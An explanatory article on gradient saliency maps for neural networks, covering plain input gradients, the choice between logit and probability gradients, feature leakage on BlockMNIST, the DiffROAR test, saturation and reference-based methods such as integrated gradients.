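# Gradient saliency maps, from plain input gradients to SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

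## What is a gradient saliency map?

A gradient saliency map is an image that shows how strongly a neural network's output responds to a tiny change in each part of its input. For a network that classifies photographs, the map has the same height and width as the photograph, and its brightest pixels mark where a small change in colour would most change the network's score for a chosen class. Researchers use these maps to find out which parts of an input a prediction depends on. The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and why they give the outputs they do. It is one of the oldest methods in that field and among those that need the least computation.

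The standard form comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). Its well-known defects are that the map often looks like static and that a feature that matters to the prediction can appear black. Much of the later research aims to fix these defects, for instance by averaging over noisy copies of the input or by changing the rules of the computation. Researchers have also extended the maps from images to DNA and text.

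### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of numbers, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour photograph uses three grids, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers. An image classifier is a function that turns this list into one number for each class, called the class score or logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. Much of the work on saliency maps uses networks trained for ILSVRC, a yearly image recognition contest that used pictures from the ImageNet collection. The most widely used version of the contest data has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*), so a network for this task outputs 1,000 scores.

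The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Writing S_c for the score of class c, it computes

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all classes. The probability of "dog" can thus rise because the dog score went up, or because the scores of other classes went down.

The network computes the scores from the pixels through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, which are fixed after training, and adds up the results plus a constant. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, the same small grid of weights slides over every position of the picture. Each sum then goes through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is called active when its sum is positive. Some networks also contain max-pooling layers, which shrink the picture by keeping only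 the largest number in each small block. For example, a block that holds 3, 7, 1 and 2 becomes 7.

### Derivatives and the backward pass

A derivative is a rate of change. If raising one input value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.06, the derivative of the score with respect to that value is about 6. The input gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for every input value, taken at a given input.

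A backward pass through the network computes all these derivatives at once, whereas nudging the input values one at a time would take 30,000 extra runs for the 100-by-100 picture. The pass uses the chain rule, which says that the derivative of a sequence of steps is the product of the derivatives of the steps. It starts with the number 1 at the chosen score and works back towards the pixels. At a weighted sum, it multiplies by the weight of each connection, and where several paths meet, it adds their values. A ReLU passes the value back unchanged if the unit was active and replaces it with zero if not. Max-pooling passes the whole value to the position that held the largest number (the 7 above) and zero to the other positions in the block. Every deep-learning library can already do this, because training uses the same pass to find the derivatives with respect to the weights.

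A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to do by hand. Let

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1),

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂),

S = 3h₁ − 2h₂.

At the input (1, 2), the first sum is 3 and the second is −4, so only the first unit is active and the score is 3 · 3 = 9. In the backward pass, the first unit receives 3 and the second receives −2. The active unit passes on its 3, while the inactive unit replaces its −2 with 0. Multiplying the 3 by the first unit's weights gives 3 · 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 · 1 = 3 for x₂. The input gradient is therefore (6, 3), and a map of this two-pixel image would show x₁ twice as bright as x₂.

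At the input (4, 1) the sums are 8 and 5, both units are active, and the score is 14. The second unit's weight of −2 therefore contributes to the gradient as well. The derivative for x₁ becomes 3 · 2 − 2 · 2 = 2, and the one for x₂ becomes 3 · 1 + (−2) · (−3) = 9. The derivative for x₂ is now the larger one, although the weights have not changed. An input gradient describes a network at one point, so the ranking of pixels can differ greatly from one image to another.

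The same arithmetic works for larger networks, with more steps. In *NeuralSens*, Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) write the input derivatives of a fully connected network as a matrix product that alternates each layer's weights with the derivatives of its activation functions. For ReLU networks, those derivatives are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so the input gradient is the product of the weight matrices with the inactive units removed.

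### Input gradients before 2013

Researchers differentiated networks with respect to their inputs long before deep learning, mostly to decide which input variables they could remove. Pizarroso and colleagues cite such work from 1994 onwards, and *Feature Saliency Measures*, a 1997 survey, contrasts "derivative-based" measures of a feature's importance with measures based on the size of its weights. The phrase "saliency map" is nearly as old, but it first had a different meaning. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained a network on 64 brain scans to predict how fast people were moving their eyes. They defined the saliency of a point in the brain as the change in training error when that point is removed from the input. Their map highlighted the visual cortex, but it described the whole data set rather than any single scan.

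In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used gradients to explain single predictions. They defined an "explanation vector" as the gradient of the predicted class probability at one data point. The size of each entry gives the strength of a feature's influence, and its sign shows whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the probability. In their main test, they trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that outputs probabilities, to predict from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether a compound causes mutations. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures that chemists knew to be toxic ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, while five known to cancel toxicity had a mean rank of 138. The individual gradients also captured an exception.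 Epoxides make most molecules mutagenic but not steroids, and the epoxide gradient was just below zero in nearly all steroids that contained epoxide and positive in nearly all other compounds that contained it.

In the same year, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) used the same derivative in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* to produce a picture of what excites a hidden unit in general, rather than to explain a given photograph. They started from an image of random pixels, computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image, moved the image a little in that direction, and repeated this until the activation stopped rising.

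### The standard procedure

Simonyan and colleagues brought both uses to a large convolutional network trained on the ILSVRC-2013 data. Their argument for the saliency map begins with a case where the answer is plain. Suppose the score were a linear function of the image I, written out as one long vector:

S_c(I) = w_cᵀ I + b_c.

Then the size of each weight in w_c would show how much the corresponding pixel counts. The score of a deep network is far from linear, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it. This is the first-order Taylor expansion,

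S_c(I) ≈ wᵀ I + b, where w is the derivative of S_c with respect to I at I₀.

So w plays the role of the weights. In the two-unit network above, the score near (1, 2) is 6x₁ + 3x₂ − 3, and the approximation is exact until an input changes enough to switch a unit on or off. Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted pixels with large derivatives as those that need the least change to affect the score the most. They expected these pixels to coincide with the object. Most later disputes are about this expectation, which the Taylor argument does not prove.

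The procedure itself is short:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, normally the one with the highest score.
2. Run one backward pass from that class score to the image. This gives one derivative for every colour value of every pixel.
3. Drop the signs by taking absolute values.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of the three colour values. Derivatives of −0.8 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.1 for blue give the pixel a brightness of 0.8. (Later authors have combined the channels in other ways.)
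5. Do all this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the picture and average the ten maps, since the network's classification procedure used ten such versions as well.

The starting point in step 2 is the raw score, before the softmax. Differentiating the probability instead would give

∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂x),

which mixes the gradients of all the other classes into the map. Simonyan and colleagues met the problem in a companion experiment, in which they generated an image for each class by the method of Erhan and colleagues. When they maximised the probability rather than the score, the pictures were less distinct, and they explained this by the fact that a probability can also rise through the fall of its rivals.

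"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether the maps find objects by entering them in the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, where a program must draw a box around the object it names. The brightest pixels may cover only the most telling part of an object, such as an animal's head, so the paper did not simply threshold the map. Instead, it used the map to initialise GraphCut, an algorithm that divides an image into foreground and background by colour. The brightest 5% of pixels supplied the foreground colours and the dimmest 30% supplied the background colours. GraphCut then labelled every pixel, and the largest connected piece of foreground determined the box. The procedure was repeated for each of the network's five best guesses at the class.

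The top-5 error was 46.4%, much higher than the 29.9% of the winning entry, which had learned from hand-drawn boxes. But the network of Simonyan and colleagues had seen only class labels in training, and it still beat the 50.0% of their own entry from the year before, an older kind of system trained on boxes. The maps evidently carry information about where objects are, though it is hard to tell how much from this figure. Some of the error comes from misclassification, since the network missed the right class in its top five on 17.7% of the validation images. Some of the success must come from GraphCut, and the paper contains no control run in which the algorithm starts from, say, the middle of the picture.

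### Variants, and a present-day example

The weakness most users noticed was that the maps looked noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which calls them "sensitivity maps", describes those made from raw gradients as "typically visually noisy". Some of the proposed remedies process the gradient after it is computed, some change the rules of the backward pass at the ReLU units, and one changes how the network is trained. The deconvnet, a visualisation method from 2013, had already departed from the true derivative at the ReLU units. Most of the remedies need no more computation than the original method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), reports that nearly every gradient method needs a single backward pass, with SmoothGrad as the main exception.

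| Method | Formula or rule | Backward passes per map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient map | ∂S/∂xᵢ, usually without its sign | 1 |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∂S/∂xᵢ over N copies of the input, each with random noise added | N |
| Deconvnet | at each ReLU, pass the incoming value R back if R > 0, otherwise pass 0 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | at each ReLU, pass R back if R > 0 and the unit was active, otherwise pass 0 | 1 |
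| Input-gradient penalty | during training, add a term such as λ · Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ)² to the loss L, with λ setting its strength | 1, once training is over |

Students usually start with the plain map. In *Introduction to Computer Vision*, lecture notes for a course at the University of Washington, Birchfield (2026) has them build one for a small network that distinguishes cats from automobiles, then use the method to detect a network that relies on an added mark. In this second network's training set, every automobile image, but no cat image, has a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top-left corner. The network classifies 98% of test images correctly when the square is present and 63% when it is absent. Accuracy on marked images alone would not reveal this reliance, but the saliency maps do. On marked images, their brightest point falls inside the square 96% of the time, against 0% for a network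 trained on unmarked images. Birchfield explains in the preface that an AI model wrote most of the text, so these numbers are best treated as a classroom demonstration.

On images without the square, the cheating network's saliency maps still peak in that corner 56% of the time. Grad-CAM, a coarser method that takes derivatives at a late layer instead of at the pixels, peaks there 92% of the time. Birchfield attributes the difference to pixel-level noise in the saliency maps. Both figures are far above chance, because the corner covers only about 2% of the picture. The corner is probably bright, even though it contains only ordinary background, because the derivative measures how a change there would affect the network's output, and a white patch there would affect it a great deal.

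## Does a large gradient mean that a pixel was evidence for the prediction?

A large gradient at a pixel means that a small change there would move the score. It does not follow that the pixel, as it stands in the picture, helped to produce the score. Take a score that depends on two features,

S = 3a + 0.5b,

at the input a = 0, b = 4. The input gradient is (3, 0.5), so a saliency map would show a six times as bright as b. But the score is 2, and b supplied all of it, since 3 · 0 = 0 and 0.5 · 4 = 2. The gradient measures sensitivity, the effect of a tiny change. Someone who asks for the evidence behind a prediction usually wants to know how much each feature contributed.

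Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the two quantities local and global attribution. In their example, a model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The local attributions are the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. The global attributions are the amounts each investment contributes to the total. If the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. Researchers still use the derivative as a stand-in for the contribution. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes the plain gradient as a method that interprets sensitivity "directly as explanations to decisions".

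Unlike a gradient, a contribution needs a reference point. The sums above compare each investment with zero dollars, and the same convention makes the contribution of a = 0 zero. This convention is more questionable for pixels, because zero means black, and black may be what identifies a panther. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions and that its results are meaningful only relative to them.

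The gradient avoids this choice, but in a linear model it does not depend on the input. Here it is (3, 0.5) for any a and b. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) notes that, as a result, a statistic built from score gradients to detect mislabelled examples takes the same value for every example if the network is linear. The survey's experiments on linear models therefore used the gradient of the probability, which varies between examples.

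### Which output to differentiate

Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the class score, or logit, while Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated the probability. A third option is the logarithm of the probability, whose negative is the usual training loss for classifiers. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k).

The derivative of the last term is Σ_k exp(S_k) · ∂S_k/∂x divided by Σ_k exp(S_k), which is an average of the class gradients weighted by their probabilities. Hence

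∂ log P_c/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂x.

The probability gradient from the previous section is this expression times P_c. Since P_c is the same for every pixel, the two gradients produce maps that differ only in brightness scale. The logit gradient can produce quite a different map because it lacks the subtraction.

To see what the subtraction does, give the example above a second class with the score T = 3a. At a = 0, b = 4, the scores are 2 and 0, and the first class has a probability of about 0.88. The three gradients for the first class are:

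| Output | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 0.06 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.05 |

Feature a raises both scores equally, so it cannot change which class wins or by how much, but the logit gradient still ranks it first.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this into a general objection. Add any function g(x) to every logit. The softmax becomes

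exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(g) exp(S_c) / (exp(g) Σ_k exp(S_k)) = P_c,

so every probability is what it was before, for every input. Yet every logit gradient has gained the term ∂g/∂x. In the two-class example, g is 3a. For an image classifier one could choose g(x) = vᵀx, where v is a picture of a teapot. All the logit gradients would then contain a teapot, although the network would classify exactly as before. The log-probability gradient is immune, because the probabilities add up to 1 and ∂g/∂x cancels.

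*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on a working image classifier, using the late-layer method Grad-CAM. The alteration added the same term to every logit, and that term depended on one corner position of the last pooling layer. This strongly distorted heatmaps computed from the logits but did not change those computed from the probabilities. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) extends the argument to class activation maps, which are heatmaps made from weighted sums of late-layer activations.

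The teapot was added deliberately, but the objection also applies to ordinary networks, because training through a softmax constrains only the differences between logits. Any component that all the logits share is a by-product of training, and a saliency map computed from a single logit includes that component's gradient.

The gradient of the log-probability nearly vanishes when the network is confident. This shrinks the whole map by a common factor, which matters little for ranking pixels within an image but a lot for comparing gradient sizes between images. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs with missing parts, uses the logit for this reason. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can swamp such small gradients. They also show that loss gradients can be manipulated while changing the loss only slightly. Adding a sine wave of height ε and frequency m changes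 the loss by at most ε but its slope by up to m · ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 10.

Researchers have not settled on which output to use. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours the probability, except for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and suggests considering the log-probability as an alternative. In the tests of *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient methods sometimes did better with logits and sometimes with probabilities, though logits helped them locate the relevant region. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated. It proves that a Grad-CAM map for the probability, before its final ReLU, is a weighted sum of differences between the chosen class's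 map and the maps of rival classes, so regions highlighted for a rival tend to disappear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) computes its maps from negative log-probabilities.

### Why logit gradients show objects at all

If the logit gradient could be anything, it is odd that in practice it often resembles the object. Srinivas and Fleuret looked for the reason in a second way to read a classifier. Treat exp(S_c(x)), divided by a constant, as the probability density of meeting the image x together with the class c. Bayes' rule then returns the ordinary softmax, so this reading is available for any classifier. If all classes are equally common, the density of images within class c satisfies

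log p(x | c) = S_c(x) + constant,

and the logit gradient is the gradient of this log-density. It points towards changes that would make the picture a more typical dog, whether or not they help to tell dogs from cats. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that the maps look sensible because this implicit density happens to resemble the true distribution of images.

They tested the idea by making the resemblance better or worse. They trained an 18-layer ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score-matching, an extra loss term that favours densities with peaks at real images. The term is the average over the data of

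trace(∇² log p) + ½ ‖∇ log p‖²,

where ∇ stands for derivatives with respect to the image. It is low when the log-density curves downwards around a training image and is nearly flat at the image itself. Computing the curvature exactly would be too slow, so they estimated it by comparing the logit of each image with the logit of a noisy copy. A second version, "anti-score-matching", rewarded upward curvature up to a limit, and a third only penalised the size of the gradient.

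To check the densities, Srinivas and Fleuret generated images for each class from random inputs, using the method of Erhan and colleagues. They then measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
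| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

To test the maps, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and recorded the accuracy that remained. The score-matched and penalised networks did best and the anti-score-matched network did worst. But those two networks might just tolerate altered pixels better, so they repeated the test on the standard network alone, using the gradients of each of the four networks in turn to choose the pixels. The standard network remained more accurate when the pixels were chosen using the gradients of the score-matched or penalised network than when they were chosen using its own.

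This result is surprising if a gradient map is supposed to describe one particular network, because it suggests that much of what looks right in a good map is information about the images. The case for the density explanation is weaker. The gradient-size penalty is not designed to match any density, yet it gave the most recognisable images, and the second half of the score-matching term is the same penalty. Smoothness alone may therefore account for much of the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret do not settle this or explain why standard training produces a reasonable density. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only on networks trained with one of the two regularisers.

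### BlockMNIST, where the evidence is known

With ordinary photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network used. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) removes this uncertainty with a data set called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and determines the class. The null block contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same in every image. The block on top is chosen at random.

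Shah and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a ResNet on these images, and both reached 99.99% test accuracy. Blanking out the null block changed almost none of the predictions, so the block was not evidence for them. Yet both networks' gradient maps highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues explain this as "feature leakage", meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where the decisive feature appears in other images. A control experiment with BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit is always in the upper block, supports this explanation. Standard networks trained on it produce maps that highlight the digit and leave the square dark. The bright null blocks are unlikely to be left over from the random initial weights, because Shah and colleagues found on four ordinary image data sets that the gradients after training were at least ten times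 as large as the initial gradients and uncorrelated with them.

They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input consists of d blocks of numbers. One of the first d/2 blocks contains the signal, whose sign gives the class, and everything else is weak noise. For an infinitely wide network with one layer of ReLU units, they proved that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a loss gradient of equal size on all d/2 blocks where the signal could be, and zero on the rest. If training converges, it converges to a classifier with this margin, but they did not prove that every such classifier leaks.

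In a small example, each input is ten numbers, all zero except for a 1 or −1 in one of the first five places. The sign of the score S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every input correctly, but the gradient of S is 1 in all five places, including the four that hold zeros. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

This gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since adding 1 in any of the five places would raise the score by 1. Similarly, the null block in BlockMNIST is bright because the network would respond to digit-like strokes there. Shah and colleagues grant that this seems natural in hindsight, but they object to using the maps to look for evidence, because a user would then wrongly conclude that the null block mattered.

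In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered, within a fixed limit, to raise its error as much as possible. Plain gradient maps from networks trained this way showed the digit and left the null block dark. Five other methods, including SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and a method that covers patches of the image, also highlighted the null block in standard networks but not in adversarially trained ones.

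*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reproduces the leakage with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference image to the input. A standard network was again highly accurate but showed substantial leakage, which fine-tuning on 20 cleaned examples reduced. The paper treats leakage as a fault in the network, since a network should not rely on uninformative regions. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the original blanking test, in which the networks hardly relied on the null block.

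### DiffROAR, a test on photographs

For real images, Shah and colleagues used an indirect test called DiffROAR. It works as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the pixel values of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only the top k% of values in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other values to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy and measure its test accuracy.
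4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom k% from the accuracy for the top k%.

If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the difference should be positive. A random ranking gives zero on average. The network is retrained because one that has only seen whole photographs may fail on mostly black ones for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

For standard networks, the results ranged from good to worse than random. The difference was positive for a fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers and close to zero for one trained on pictures of clothing. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below about 40%, meaning that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive differences on all four data sets, and these grew with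 larger budgets. For three other convolutional designs at k = 20%, the difference was roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with standard training and about 15 with adversarial training.

The logit shift cannot explain these failures. Shah and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset with gradients of the loss, which the shift does not affect, and standard networks still failed for k below 30%. Switching to the log-probability therefore removes the effect of the shift but does not fix these failures.

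DiffROAR has a serious limitation, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that the retrained network learns the same features as the original. A new network could use pixels that the old one ignored, and the outline of the blanked-out area may itself reveal the class. The negative scores are therefore weaker evidence than BlockMNIST, where the answer is known in advance, but both tests show the same contrast between standard and adversarial training. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct faces from recognition networks, adds visual evidence. The gradients of its adversarially trained networks traced eyes, noses and mouths, and more robust networks generally had more recognisable gradients.

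Adversarial training can't repair the saliency map of an existing network. It produces a different network, usually with lower accuracy on ordinary images, and a clean map of the new network doesn't explain the old one.

### When sensitivity is the right question

The best defence of the gradient is that it answers its own question exactly. It gives the true rate of change of the chosen output at the chosen input, with no reference image and no approximation. For some purposes that is what one needs. Ancona and colleagues give the example of adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. If every input value may move by at most ε, the largest change in the score is, to first order,

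ε · Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|,

and the signs of the derivatives tell the attacker which way to move each value. Take a colour image with 30,000 values and an average derivative of only 0.0002. Moving every value by one step on the scale from 0 to 255 can then shift the score by about 6, as long as the score stays close to its linear approximation. An attacker who wants to change the predicted class would differentiate the difference between two logits, in which any shared term g(x) cancels.

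Sensitivity can also reveal what a network would react to if it were present, like the white square in Birchfield's example. On images without the square, a method that measured only contributions would probably not have marked the corner, since an absent square cannot have contributed to the score. The bright corner in the gradient map is a good clue to what the network had learned, although it is misleading about why the network labelled such an image as it did.

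## Why can a feature that matters have a gradient of zero?

The null block in BlockMNIST was bright in the gradient maps although it was not evidence for the prediction. A feature can also be evidence and have a gradient of zero. This happens through saturation, when the output rises as the feature appears and then levels off. Once the output is level, a tiny change in the feature doesn't affect it, so the feature's pixels can be dark in the map however much the feature contributed as the output rose. For example, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 5 · exp(−5) ≈ 0.034.

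### Redundant evidence

Suppose a classifier's dog score needs either a muzzle or a tail, and one of them is enough:

f = min(1, a + b),

where a and b are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. At a = b = 1 the sum is 2 and the cap holds the output at 1. Raising or lowering either feature slightly changes nothing, so both derivatives are zero. Removing both features takes the output from 1 to 0.

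Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, build this function from a single ReLU unit, h = ReLU(1 − a − b), with f = 1 − h. At a = b = 1 the unit's sum is −1, so the unit is inactive and the gradient is zero for both inputs. They point out that methods that remove one feature at a time and watch the output also fail on this example. Removing only the muzzle leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and so does removing only the tail. Removing both lowers the output to 0, which shows that they matter.

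Language models contain the same structure. Most are transformers, in which each position in a text collects information from other positions through attention. The network computes a score for each position, a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted sum of the values stored at those positions. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the result is 1. If one of the two high scores disappears, its weight moves to the other high-scoring position, which holds the same value, and the result is still 1. If both disappear, the weight moves to the third position and the result drops to 0.

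They also derive what happens to the gradient. Write t_j for the score of position j, s_j for its weight, and g_j for the derivative of the network's output z with respect to that weight. Then

∂z/∂t_j = s_j · Σ_{k≠j} s_k · (g_j − g_k).

Positions with the same g cancel in this sum, and positions with little weight contribute little. With weights of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04 and the values above, the derivative with respect to the first score is 0.48 · 0.04 · (1 − 0) ≈ 0.019, although the derivative with respect to the first weight is 1. Edin and colleagues call the effect attention self-repair and report that it occurred in every language model they examined. It doesn't necessarily make a word's whole input gradient vanish, because derivatives also flow back through the values. It mostly removes the part of the gradient that would show why the network attended to that word.

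### A unit past its threshold

A single feature can saturate without any help from a second one. The standard example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, yet moving x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement that they call Sensitivity. If an input and a reference input differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this test. (Averaging over noisy copies can pass it if the noise is large enough to carry x back below 1.)

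This curve also appears whenever a score depends on two features being present together. The function min(a, b) can be written as a − ReLU(a − b), and with a fixed at 1 it becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − b), the function above. At a = 1 and b = 3, the derivative is 1 with respect to a and 0 with respect to b. The output still depends on b, because setting b to 0 lowers it from 1 to 0. Removing one feature at a time reveals this dependence, unlike in the muzzle-and-tail case.

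The gradient is also zero when a unit's input is below its threshold. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero although the output would rise if x₁ + x₂ exceeded 2. This is a weaker objection to gradients, because the output at (0, 0) is zero, so x₁ and x₂ have contributed nothing there for an explanation to miss. The gradient does not reflect the possible effect of a larger change.

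ReLU units can have a gradient of exactly zero. The gradient of a smooth function such as tanh, common in older recurrent networks, only approaches zero, but it can get close enough to blank a saliency map. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) used recurrent networks with a known mechanism and an adjustable degree of saturation. When the slope of tanh was about 0.0000005, gradient times input produced heatmaps that were zero everywhere. Integrated gradients performed much better.

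### A confident softmax

With two classes, the probability p of the first class depends only on the difference between the two scores. The slope of p with respect to that difference is p(1 − p), a special case of the softmax derivative in the previous section. This slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller.

Differentiating the logit fixes this problem because it leaves out the final softmax. It doesn't help with redundant evidence or a unit past its threshold, because in both cases the function levels off before the logit. If f in the examples above is itself the logit, its derivatives are still zero. Softmax saturation is also the least harmful of the three problems, because a confident two-class softmax dims the whole map evenly, whereas the other two darken some features and leave others bright.

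A transformer also has a softmax inside every attention layer, which remains even when one differentiates the logit. If a position already takes 99% of the attention, the slope of its attention weight with respect to its own score is again 0.0099. *AtP* (2024) used gradients to estimate which components of a language model matter for a given behaviour, and found that the estimate rated many components of the attention scores far too low. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using gradients only for the rest of the network, corrected many of these underestimates.

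Even methods that measure contributions can be misleading when applied to probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a two-class probability whose logit is x₁ + x₂, and compare each input with x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the probability is 0.5. At x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is practically 1, so x₁ contributes the whole increase of 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 100, the increase is the same, but each feature contributes 0.25. The contribution of x₁ has halved although its value has doubled. They therefore compute contributions to the logits instead, and for softmax networks they subtract the mean contribution over all classes, which cancels any component the logits share.

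### Comparison with a reference input

DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) and integrated gradients (Sundararajan et al.) both address this problem by comparing the input with a reference input and dividing the difference in output among the features. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with a reference of 0, the average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives x its full contribution of 1. However, someone has to choose the reference, and a reference of 1.5 would give x a contribution of zero.

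The usual baseline for images is black or grey, but nothing in the network requires either. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reports a test in which two baselines gave different attributions for the same input.

Using a reference does not settle every case. For min(a, b) at (1, 3), b stays larger than a along the straight path from (0, 0), so integrated gradients give b no credit. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading and designed a DeepLIFT rule that gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same example and call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

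### Measurements in trained networks

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, tested how common saturation is using 30 random ImageNet photographs and GoogLeNet, a 22-layer classifier. They multiplied each image's pixel values by a factor α, raising it from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), and recorded the probability of the top class. This probability levelled off for every image, and for most of them by α = 0.2. The logits and the activations of the intermediate layers levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

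Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the gradients of important features vanish only after the network has learned them, which would explain how training can work even though it depends on gradients. They also found that the extent of this flattening varies between networks. In a recurrent language model, all but one of 20 curves were flat near α = 1. In a network that predicts the activity of drug molecules, the flat stretch covered only about the last tenth of the path.

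Sundararajan and colleagues showed the effect on a map with a photograph that the network classified as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the brightest gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera and above it, but blacking out those areas raised the probability to 0.9966. In dim versions of the photograph, the brightest gradient pixels were on the camera itself. They then compared integrated gradients with plain gradients on 100 images in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. For 82 images, a larger share of the integrated gradients' total fell inside the box, but the average gain was only 8.4 percentage points.

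The curves are weaker evidence than they look. By the chain rule, the slope of the logit's curve is

dS(αx)/dα = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ,

with the derivatives taken at αx. A sum can be zero while its terms are large. Two pixels of equal value with derivatives of 5 and −5 cancel exactly. So a flat curve shows that the brightness of the whole picture has stopped mattering, which is what one would hope for in a network that has to recognise dim photographs. It does not show that the derivatives of individual pixels have vanished.

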